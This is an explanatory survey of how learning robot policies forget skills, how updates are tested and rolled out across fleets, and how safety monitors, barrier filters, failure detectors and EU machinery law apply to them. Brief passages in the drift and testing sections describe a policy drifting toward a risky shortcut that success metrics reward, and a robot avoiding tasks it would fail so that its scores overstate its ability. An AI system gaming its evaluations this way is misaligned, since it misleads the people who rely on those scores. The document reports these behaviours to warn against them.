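Here c_k,k is the success rate on task k just after training on it, and c_m,k is the success rate on task k after the policy has also learned task m. Suppose a robot plugs in a cable 90% of the time, then 80% after learning a second task and 40% after a third. The losses from the original 90% are 10 and 50 points, which average 30. A low average loss can be misleading, because a policy that started with a 10% success rate can't lose more than 10 points.

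### Do large pretrained policies forget less?

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on five tasks in sequence on a real robot arm. After the fifth, it scored 85 out of 100 for pushing a box, but only 20 for stacking bowls and 0 for hanging up a cup, the first two tasks it learned. The scores include partial credit for unfinished attempts.

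The researchers prevented this with experience replay, which mixes stored recordings of old tasks into the training for new ones. About 100 stored recordings were enough, compared with 500 for each new task, and the average score across the five tasks rose from 31.4 to 97.2. Storing a tenth as many worked almost as well.

Pretraining makes replay more effective. In simulated tests in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two large pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 points with replay of 2% of the old data, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. Without replay, the large models also forgot most of what they had learned. A few more training steps could restore the lost skills, but a robot in use would fail at those tasks until someone noticed and retrained it.

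Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because their tasks are too similar and may have appeared in the model's pretraining. In their own tests, when a policy alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks, training with one arm weakened its control of the other, so the researchers had to replay more two-armed recordings.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

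Imitation trains a policy towards the demonstrator's movements, even ones the policy would almost never make. On-policy reinforcement learning uses only runs by the current policy, so it mostly adjusts how often the policy makes movements it already makes. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) argue that this smaller shift protects old skills. In simulation, they used on-policy reinforcement learning to train a low-rank add-on to a large pretrained policy, which forgot almost nothing even without replaying data from earlier tasks. It forgot far more when they switched to imitation or trained all the weights. Policies that generate movements from noise, as many current ones do, often needed tighter limits on the add-on.

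*Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) compared the two approaches on a real arm that learned to pick up a banana, pick up bread, open a drawer and hang a decorative knot. Both versions used 20 demonstrations per new task and replayed five from each old one. Reinforcement learning reduced forgetting from 18.3 to 6.1 points. But during training, software rewarded the policy for proposing movements close to the demonstrated ones. The robot itself didn't practise, so the result doesn't show that practising on the job would preserve skills equally well.

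Off-policy reinforcement learning, which also reuses runs from earlier versions of the policy, gave much worse results in *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The system uses a scoring network to improve the robot's movements. As this network learns a new assembly task, its scores for old tasks become unreliable, and ordinary replay can then train the policy towards bad movements. ACCRUE instead trains the policy to reproduce its previous version's movements on stored examples of old tasks.

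The table shows the average loss on old tasks. A negative number means the policy improved. The studies used different tasks and slightly different formulas, so only results from the same study are directly comparable.

| Study | Training on new tasks | Loss in points |
|---|---|---:|
| Zhu and colleagues, real arm | Imitation | 81.0 |
| | Imitation with replay | −1.5 |
| *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, GR00T N1.5 in simulation | Imitation | 75.2 |
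| | Imitation with replay | 0.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | Imitation through an add-on | 78.7 |
| | On-policy reinforcement learning through an add-on | 0.3 |
| | On-policy reinforcement learning on all weights | 40.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, real arm | Imitation with replay | 18.3 |
| | Reinforcement learning with replay | 6.1 |
| Kim and colleagues, ACCRUE in simulation | Off-policy reinforcement learning | 42.7 |
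| | The same with ordinary replay | 51.8 |
| | ACCRUE | 6.5 |

Other work is also mixed on which training methods make a policy forget skills. *VLA-OPD* (2026) found that imitation nearly wiped out some skills that weren't in the new data, while methods that learn from the policy's own runs largely avoided this. But *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as a central failure of reinforcement learning when the reward covers only a narrow task.

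Overall, replay has the best support on real robots, but it needs suitable recordings. If the developer hasn't kept any, the original policy can sometimes produce them. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning cut success on ten earlier tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%, and proposes adding the original policy's own runs to the training data.

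### How many trials does a reliability claim need?

After learning later tasks, ACCRUE's real robot still succeeded in at least 18 of 20 trials on each earlier task. This rules out a collapse, but 20 trials are too few to show how often rare failures happen. Even for 20 successes out of 20, *Physical AI* gives a 95% lower bound of only 83.2% for the true success rate.

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each attempt. It completes n independent attempts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

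p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Engineers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that a robot fails less than 0.1% of the time. Each cycle at Neuromeka's station takes 159 seconds, so 3,000 attempts would take about 132 hours, or more than 16 eight-hour shifts. If the robot fails even once, they need more attempts.

The best result in *Learning from Fleet Experience* was 119 successes in 120 flower-arranging trials. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 95.4% to 99.98%. At 181 attempts per shift, the robot might fail anywhere from about eight times per shift to once every 26 shifts. The policy before the update had succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, so the test can't show whether the update helped.

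These calculations assume that the trials are independent and run under the same range of conditions as real use, which *CORE-RL* (2026) requires for the exact method. Three thousand attempts with one box of parts on one robot don't meet this requirement. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the similar point that, for unfamiliar objects, the number of different objects matters more than the number of attempts.

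Detecting a small decline also takes many trials. If an update lowers the success rate from 99% to 97%, engineers need roughly 600 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They can sometimes stop sooner with the sequential test that Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Binary Success*. Adapted to look for a decline, the test starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by

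1 + ξ(r_old − r_new)

where r_old and r_new are the two versions' results between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight chosen from the earlier trials. If the new version is at least as good, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so engineers can check it after every pair and stop when it does.

The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, with the largest savings when it counted partial progress. It helps less when failures are rare, because the score doesn't change when both versions succeed. With success rates of 99% and 97%, only about 4% of pairs have different outcomes.

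### What earlier tests still prove after an update

After an update, the robot's 3,000 successful attempts are evidence about the old policy, not the new one. A robot that gets new weights every day can't finish a 132-hour test of any version by itself. A fleet of 96 robots could make 3,000 attempts in about an hour and a half, but people would still have to reset the scenes and grade the results.

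Some of the old evidence still applies if engineers can show that the new policy rarely behaves differently. They can feed recorded camera images from the old policy's runs to both versions, using the same random noise, and compare the movements. If the old policy fails in at most a share p of runs, and the new one would depart from it in at most a share d, then

new failure rate ≤ p + d

This holds because the two policies produce the same run until their movements first differ. Suppose the old policy had no failures in 3,000 runs, and the new one makes the same movements throughout another 3,000 recorded runs. The old failure rate and the share of runs in which the policies differ are then each below about 0.1%, so the new failure rate is below about 0.2%, with at least 90% confidence.

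Two versions of a policy almost never output exactly the same numbers, so engineers must decide how much difference is harmless. A millimetre may not matter when the robot folds a towel, but it can ruin a cable insertion. Comparing outputs also can't validate the skill the update was meant to change, so engineers need new trials for that.

Changing only part of a network can still change its behaviour a lot. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) found that training one block of a VLA could work about as well as training the whole model. Training one block may therefore also be enough to make the robot worse at other tasks.

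More of a robot's old test results can stay valid after retraining if its skills are separate modules. If Neuromeka's engineers retrained only the network that inserts cables, their tests of the grasping network would still apply, because grasping happens first and receives the same inputs. They would have to retest insertion, and also soldering, because the new network might leave the cable in a slightly different position.

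### How updates spread faults through a fleet

When robots share a policy, an update can fix a problem or introduce a fault on all of them at once. If an update adds a failure in 0.5% of attempts, one robot has about one extra failure per shift, while 96 robots together have 87. Spare robots don't help if they run the same policy.

A large fleet also reveals rare faults sooner. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear about once every 55 shifts on one robot, but about every four and a half hours across 96 robots. This helps only if the robots report the fault and someone connects the reports.

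Updating a policy too often can also make it worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 16 robots practised phone packaging. Their policy reached 86.7% success when it was updated every 500 training steps, 75.0% when updated every 100, and 80.0% when updated every 1,500. The paper suggests that very short intervals leave too little time to gather experience with each version.

### Gradual drift

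A policy that trains on its own successful runs can gradually change in ways its developers didn't intend. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut close to a fixture in 10% of runs. The shortcut succeeds 99% of the time and the safer route 90%. If each new version takes the shortcut as often as it appeared among the previous version's successful runs, the shortcut's share rises to 10.9% after one round and to about half after 23. The success rate also rises each round, so a developer who monitors only that number sees improvement.

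Comparing each version only with the previous one would probably miss this change, because a difference of one percentage point is hard to detect. Developers should therefore also compare new versions with a fixed, approved one, and track measures such as distance from the fixture as well as success. Restarting each round from the original pretrained model, as Physical Intelligence did with π∗0.6, also limits drift but doesn't remove it, because the new training data still come from the robot's changing behaviour.

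*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes how a robot's test score can overstate its real ability. If the robot can influence which tasks it attempts, it may avoid those it is likely to fail.

### Tests before release

A regression test suite is a fixed set of old tasks that every new version of a robot's policy must pass. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* proposes the stricter rule that no update may worsen a skill that matters to safety, even if it improves other skills. The survey found no humanoid system that explicitly enforces such a rule.

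That rule would be hard to apply with only a few trials per skill. Suppose a suite tests 50 skills 20 times each, and the policy must succeed at least 18 times on every skill. That takes 1,000 trials, or about 44 hours at 159 seconds each. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time at every skill would still fail the suite about 98% of the time by chance. Yet a skill whose success rate had fallen to 80% would have a 21% chance of passing. A workable suite therefore needs more trials for the most important skills and a second round for any that seem to have declined.

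Simulation can supply many more trials, but its results need checking against real ones. RoboReel's correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real success came from only six data points. Engineers can correct for a simulator's error by running the same trials in both settings. For example, if the robot succeeds in 94 of 100 simulated trials but only 90 of the matching real ones, the simulator overestimates success by about four points. If a much larger simulated test then gives 95%, the corrected estimate is 91%. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this method can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when individual simulated and real results agree closely, but gives no reduction when they are nearly unrelated. The agreement can also weaken as the real robot's parts wear.

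### Trial releases, version records and rollback

After these tests, the operator can install the update on a few robots first. A fault would then affect five robots, for example, instead of 96. Five robots complete about 905 attempts in a shift, and if every attempt succeeds, the failure rate is probably below 0.33%. The trial should include robots that didn't supply the training data. A trial on the original robot alone might have missed the collapse in stool assembly that followed training on one robot's corrections.

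Operators also need to know which policy version produced each movement, especially when robots receive updates at different times. The fleet system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* attaches the policy version to every reply it sends a robot, along with identifiers for the station, run and step. Engineers can use such records to check whether failures began with a particular update.

Rollback returns the robots to an earlier approved version. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* lists it among the controls people should keep because it still works after an update has passed every check and gone into use. But restoring the weights may not be enough. A policy usually outputs scaled numbers that other software converts into movements. If an output of 0.5 meant 5 cm under the old scale and means 10 cm under the new one, the old weights will produce movements twice as large. Zhu and colleagues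 found that keeping this scale consistent was critical when a policy learned tasks in sequence. The operator therefore has to restore the scaling, camera settings and any stored instructions along with the weights, then test the combination.

### The cost of freezing a policy

A manufacturer can freeze the policy between approved releases while training new versions separately. The robots then run tested weights but keep their known faults until the next release.

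Suppose a fix would reduce the failure rate from 4% to 1% on ten robots. Delaying it for 20 shifts would cause about 1,090 extra failures. If each is a loose cable that takes 47 seconds to repair, the delay would add about 14 hours of work, which may be acceptable for the sake of thorough testing. Freezing the policy also doesn't keep performance constant, because parts, surroundings and the robot's own body continue to change.

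Results from AgiBot's robots show the risks of both withholding updates and releasing them automatically. Fleet practice raised success at phone charging from 60.0% to 97.5%, so robots kept on the old version would have kept failing in 40% of attempts. But practice with only four robots lowered success at phone packaging from 79.2% to 50.8%, and an automatic release would have given every robot the worse policy. About 30 trials of each version would usually be enough to detect a decline that large.

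If a fault costs money but doesn't endanger anyone, the manufacturer could therefore release a fix after a short test and a trial on a few robots. It could reserve the longest tests for changes that could hurt someone. If the fault itself is dangerous, the operator should take the robot off the affected task until a tested fix is ready.

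## How are learning robots kept safe around people while they work?

A policy can pass careful testing and still occasionally make a dangerous movement, so engineers don't rely on the policy to protect people. They add a separate safety function that measures something simple, such as the distance to the nearest person, and can slow or stop the motors whatever the policy outputs.

As with separate skill modules, most tests of the safety function stay valid if engineers retrain only the policy. They still have to check the assumptions behind those tests, because a new policy might move the arm faster or pick up a heavier part, and the robot would then need more room to brake.

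### Keeping a safe distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it. The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, has taken over the formula. The minimum distance is

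S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + b + m

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, t_r the reaction time, t_s the stopping time and b the braking distance. The margins m cover errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. If nothing measures the person's speed, the rule uses a default of 1.6 m/s, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

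Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes evenly over 0.3 s:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---:|
| Person's travel until the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Margins | | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

At 2 m/s with the same brakes, the distance grows to 2.12 m. At 0.25 m/s it shrinks to 0.51 m, so people can come closer when the robot slows down. Many workplaces use this to set up three zones, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes as green for full speed, yellow for reduced speed and red for a stop.

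The calculated distance is only as accurate as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of just 0.236 m for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, before adding margins for the person's position. The example assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 s and travels 5 cm while braking, but an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s would travel 25 cm in that time. It also assumes a reaction time of 4 ms. With a braking distance of 25 cm and another 0.1 s for the sensor to detect the person, the distance rises to about 1.1 m.

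### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows contact but limits how hard the robot can hit or press. The robot's maximum speed depends on its mass and shape, and on tables of tolerable force and pressure for each part of the human body. Engineers check the force and pressure by having the robot strike a measuring device with springs and padding that imitate the body. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) compares power and force limiting with the separation rule.

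The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv². If the arm behaves like a 4 kg mass on impact, an energy limit of 0.49 J for the hand allows a speed of about 0.5 m/s, and a limit of 0.11 J for the face allows about 0.23 m/s. Clamping needs a separate check because a hand trapped between the gripper and a table can't move away.

### Neuromeka's learned safety monitor

Kim and colleagues ran their soldering station without a fence. A laser scanner measured the surroundings in three dimensions, and ten times per second a neural network predicted which 5 cm cells contained something other than the robot. A stop zone covered the working area, and a slowdown zone extended 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. If objects filled more than 0.1% of the stop zone, the robot stopped. If they filled more than 0.1% of the slowdown zone alone, the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed.

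The researchers compared the learned monitor with a conventional rule by replaying sensor recordings from the production of ten motors. The learned monitor added 9% to production time, while the conventional rule, which stopped the robot whenever the scanner detected anything within 0.2 m of the table, added 23%. A third version, with stop zones that grew and shrank with the speed of each part of the arm, added 11%.

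They also calculated that, at the reduced speed, the robot could hit someone with up to 0.295 J of energy. This is below the limits they used for the hand (0.49 J) and chest (1.6 J) but 2.7 times the limit for the face. They considered contact with the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who bends down to inspect a joint would bring their face to that height. Slowing to about 43% of normal speed instead of 70% would roughly meet the face limit.

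Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. They measured lost time and calculated contact energy, but did not measure how often the monitor misses a person. The simulated training data used moving boxes in place of people, and the seven minutes of real data contained no people. The robot stops only when at least nine of the stop zone's 8,910 cells are occupied, a volume of about 1.1 litres. Fingertips might not fill that much space, though an arm reaching in would.

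Workers approached the station every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 23 times during the run. Even if the monitor responded correctly every time, 23 approaches are only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 12% of the time.

### When the safety function is itself learned

A conventional scanner compares a measured distance with a fixed limit, and engineers can check that rule directly. A learned monitor depends on its training data, so it may miss a person in an unusual posture or partly hidden behind a cart.

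A learned monitor may also need new tests after a policy update, even if its own weights stay the same. Kim and colleagues trained their monitor with arm positions close to those recorded at the station. If a new policy moves the arm differently, the monitor could classify part of the robot as a person and stop the robot needlessly, or classify a person as part of the robot.

Testing alone can't provide enough evidence that a robot is safe. A common requirement for safety functions on industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a robot would have to run for about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without such a failure.

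A learned monitor is therefore easier to justify as an extra safeguard. It can slow the robot early and prevent unnecessary stops, while a simpler certified device triggers the final stop. Neuromeka's station also had conventional speed control and a built-in collision stop, which responds only after the robot has touched something.

### Filters that correct a movement

Stopping is a crude response if a small detour would be enough. A control barrier function lets software change the policy's command only as much as safety requires. The function h measures how far the robot is from a forbidden region, and the filter allows a movement only if

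dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The robot may therefore approach the region no faster than αh. With α = 10 per second, the limit is 1 m/s at a distance of 10 cm and 0.1 m/s at 1 cm. Suppose the policy commands a movement towards a glass at 0.8 m/s from 5 cm away. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. At the boundary the permitted approach speed is zero, so a robot that starts outside the region never enters it, provided the measurements are exact and the robot follows its commands perfectly.

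Such filters work with a learned policy because they don't depend on how the policy produced the movement. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) is one of several recent studies that add barrier functions to VLAs, and it describes these functions as fast and minimally invasive.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, used a safety filter to keep the gripper, wrist and forearm of a robot controlled by π0.5 from hitting moving hazards. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share that completed the task without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

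Collisions still occurred in 27% of runs, which is far from "never". The filter relied on estimates of the object's shape and position, and updated the position only every quarter of a second. The simulated objects moved at 5 cm/s, so they travelled about 1 cm between updates. A person's hand moving at 1.6 m/s would travel 40 cm in that time. The system also chose the hazard at the start of the run, so it wouldn't protect someone who walked in later.

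The most serious weakness of Agarwal's system is that it carries out the policy's original movement when the filter can't find a safe command. Near people, the robot would instead need to switch to a tested fallback, such as a protective stop.

### Detecting that a task is going wrong

A robot can stay within its distance and force limits and still be about to drop a pan. To catch such problems, engineers can add a failure detector, which estimates during a run whether the task will fail. *SAFE* (2025) uses a small network to turn the numbers in the last layer of a vision-language-action model (VLA) into a failure score. To train it, people only have to label whole runs as successes or failures.

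The calculation takes less than a millisecond. In simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, the detector scored a random failed run higher than a random successful one about 78% of the time. The best alternative reached 74%, and guessing would give 50%.

The engineers then have to decide which score should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past runs. Suppose they record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and choose the 95th as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking. The chance that it lands above the threshold is therefore at most 5%. For N runs and a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

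⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. *SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold changes over the course of the run, because normal scores change too.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Lowering the threshold catches more failures, and catches them sooner, but also interrupts more successful runs. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central design problem and scores monitors on both false alarms and detection time.

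An alarm can also come too late, as in some of *SAFE*'s real-robot examples, where the policy had already frozen or the object had already slipped from the gripper. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to warn earlier by predicting the consequences of a proposed movement before the robot makes it. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a failure begins. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), tested on six real tasks, combines two signals and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. This can catch more kinds of failure, but if each signal has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could be as high as 10%.

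None of these detectors replaces a safety function. Without the filter, Agarwal's simulated robot completed 62.9% of its runs, and more than half of the completed runs included a collision. A detector trained only on task success would learn to treat those collisions as normal.

### When conditions no longer match the calibration

The conformal guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If a factory installs different lamps, successful runs may score higher, and far more than 5% of them could trigger an alarm. Failed runs may also start to look normal.

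In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare *SAFE* for such changes by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real arm controlled by the π0 policy, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But more than half the test runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, their detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for an alarm on every run.

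These scores are averages over nine alarm settings, so a well-chosen setting might do better. They still show how poorly a detector can perform outside its original conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may fail on changes unlike those in their added runs.

Retraining the policy can cause the same problem, because it changes the internal numbers that the detector reads. Engineers need to recalibrate the detector after each update. At Neuromeka's cycle time of 159 seconds, 99 successful runs would take more than four hours.

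### Robots that ask for help

Some mistakes begin before the robot moves, because an instruction is ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The paper's system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help.

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
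2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold, which the researchers set using 400 examples with known answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

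In a food-sorting test with a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked in 92% of the trials. The language models were much weaker than current ones. In a kitchen test, KnowNo needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, so a more capable model might ask less often.

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the model receives a correct description of the scene, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. Even when the planner's confidence is high, the robot could still put a metal bowl in the microwave if the camera system had labelled the bowl as plastic. The guarantee also covers only situations like the 400 examples.

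### Hot tools, sharp tools and falling robots

A soldering iron can burn someone with almost no force, so Neuromeka's calculation for blunt contact doesn't cover it. Stopping the robot may make the injury worse if the tip is already touching a hand. A knife poses a similar problem because it concentrates force on a tiny area. A push of 50 N spread over 5 cm² produces 10 N/cm², but the same push on a 1 mm² edge produces 5,000 N/cm². Engineers can shield the tool, retract it when someone approaches, or keep the robot farther from people.

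Other hazards are hard for engineers to describe with distances or other geometry. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot always spilled the contents of a bag when it followed its original commands. The researchers trained a barrier function to recognise unsafe situations from camera images, so the filter could restrict movements that would lead to a spill. This extends filtering to such hazards, but the safety function is once again learned.

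A two-legged robot has a more basic problem, because it may fall if an emergency stop cuts its power. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m up can release about 530 J in a fall. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but the total is more than 300 times the 1.6 J limit that Kim and colleagues used for the chest. A robot 1.7 m tall could also land on someone standing beyond the 1.09 m distance in the earlier example.

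To avoid falling during a stop, a legged robot could keep its balance motors running or crouch before it cuts the power. Both options depend on a working balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. Where people can't stay clear of a possible fall, a wheeled base that stays stable without power is easier to make safe.

### Recorded injuries and the Figure lawsuit

Most of the injury record comes from conventional robots. The researcher Larry Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance, when people have to work close to the machine, so a safety system has to protect technicians as well as the people who work beside the robot every day. Industrial robots of that period mostly ran fixed programs, so these deaths can't be used to judge how dangerous learned policies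 are.

The best-known dispute about humanoid safety involves Figure, the company that tested its robots in 30 rented homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025) reports that he had warned them the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

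Gruendel also alleges that Figure drastically changed a safety plan that had influenced investors in the same month it closed the funding round. Figure told CNBC that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false, according to the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua. No court had tested either account when these reports appeared, and there has been little news of the case since.

If Gruendel is right about how strong the robot is, force limits would have to reduce its speed or power a lot to make it safe to touch. At full strength, it would have to stay away from people, which is difficult in a home.

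### One supervisor, many robots

Failure detectors and requests for help both depend on someone being free to respond. Suppose a robot runs 181 cycles per shift and fails in 4% of them. A detector that catches 80% of the failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful cycles would raise an average of 14 or 15 alarms per shift, 60% of them false.

With ten robots, one supervisor would receive about 145 alarms per shift. At an average of two minutes each, handling them would take 60% of the shift. If alarms come at random and some take much longer to handle than others, a robot would wait about three minutes on average for the supervisor. With 16 robots, alarms would take 97% of the shift, and the average wait would approach an hour.

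Watching for rare problems is also tiring. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's clock test in the 1940s, people watched a pointer for occasional double jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour. If false alarms are frequent, supervisors may start to dismiss alarms without checking them.

Occasional checks are easier to sustain, but they find problems later. Neuromeka's operator inspected finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes, and the robot could make five more between checks. That delay is acceptable for a loose cable, which is quick to repair, but it would not be for a robot that had started swinging its arm too close to people.

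A supervisor can't react fast enough to prevent a collision. If the supervisor takes one second to notice the danger and press a button, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels a metre before it begins to brake. The automatic safety function therefore has to handle immediate danger, and a robot that needs help should wait in a safe position until the supervisor is free.

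## What do laws and standards require of a machine that keeps learning?

Under European law, a machine must meet requirements mainly when someone first sells it or puts it to use. This works better for a machine that changes little, such as a press, than for a robot that learns a new task every week. EU lawmakers have responded by requiring manufacturers to plan for a machine's learning in advance, and by treating some later changes as if they created a new machine.

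The main text is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027 and binds companies directly in every member state. It distinguishes the safety function from the policy, as do engineers who keep the two separate, and it is strictest when the safety function itself learns.

### The undefined term "self-evolving behaviour"

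Several rules in the Machinery Regulation apply only to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Article 3 defines 38 terms, but not this one. A network that changes its weights during use clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a network does if engineers trained it in a laboratory and then froze its weights.

Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, reads the rules broadly, arguing that a model evolves during training, so most machine-learning components would fall under the stricter rules even if they never learn again. Boy and Juncker (2024), in *Legal and technical analysis of the new Machinery Regulation*, treat machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If the stricter rules apply only to systems with both, they might not cover a frozen network, which could use machine learning without being self-evolving.

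The recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the law, offer support for both the broad and the narrow reading. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rules either. Recital 54 justifies the strict treatment by citing such systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network also depends on data and is as opaque as one that is still learning, which favours the broad reading, although the ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrow one.

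It is even harder to classify in-context learning and RoboTTT's temporary fast weights as self-evolving or not, because the Regulation doesn't specify whether the term refers to the network or to the robot's behavior.

### Which systems need an outside check

Most manufacturers can check their own machines, declare that they meet the requirements and apply the CE marking. For the riskiest categories, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Annex I puts machine learning in these categories only if it is self-evolving and performs a safety function. This applies to both safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine.

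A policy that only moves the arm therefore doesn't need an outside check if something else protects people.

| What protects people | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| A conventional scanner, with learning used only for the robot's task | The manufacturer can check the robot. The scanner's maker can check the scanner if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the requirements |
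| A learned person detector with frozen weights | A notified body on the broad reading of "self-evolving", disputed on the narrow one |
| A learned person detector that keeps training | A notified body |

The dispute in the second row may matter less than it seems, because devices that detect people are also on a second list. Manufacturers of devices on that list can avoid using a notified body only if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement. Existing standards don't fully cover AI, so the maker of a separately sold detector would probably need a notified body under either reading of the law.

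*Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, records these bodies' agreement to assess only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine. If Neuromeka sold its soldering station in the EU, a notified body might examine the network that detects people but not the one that inserts cables. Neuromeka itself would have to check that a new cable-insertion policy didn't put the arm in positions the detector had never trained on.

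A certificate for a design lasts up to five years, and the manufacturer has to tell the notified body about changes that may affect compliance. A safety function that changed its own weights every day would be hard to reconcile with these rules, so manufacturers have a strong practical reason to freeze it even if they let the policy learn.

### Limits on learning and required records

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the design requirements. Its requirements for self-evolving machines apply even when no safety function learns, so a manufacturer that avoids assessment by a notified body still has to meet them.

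The control system must not make such a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A fence or a software boundary can keep the machine within its movement space, but keeping it to its task is harder. GEN-1.5 sometimes sorted blocks when its developers had trained it only to place one in a bowl. A robot that did this in a factory could break the rule without leaving its movement space. A manufacturer could define the task broadly, as "handling parts of up to 2 kg", but would then have to assess the hazards of everything that description covers.

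Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A robot can therefore learn where a part goes from a video of a worker, but it must not use what it learns to raise the speed limit that protects the worker. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why. A policy that outputs only movements needs additional software to do this.

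Manufacturers also have to make several kinds of record possible:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of the safety software uploaded after sale | 5 years after the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | 1 year after collection |
| Technical documentation, including risk assessment and test results | 10 years after sale or first use |

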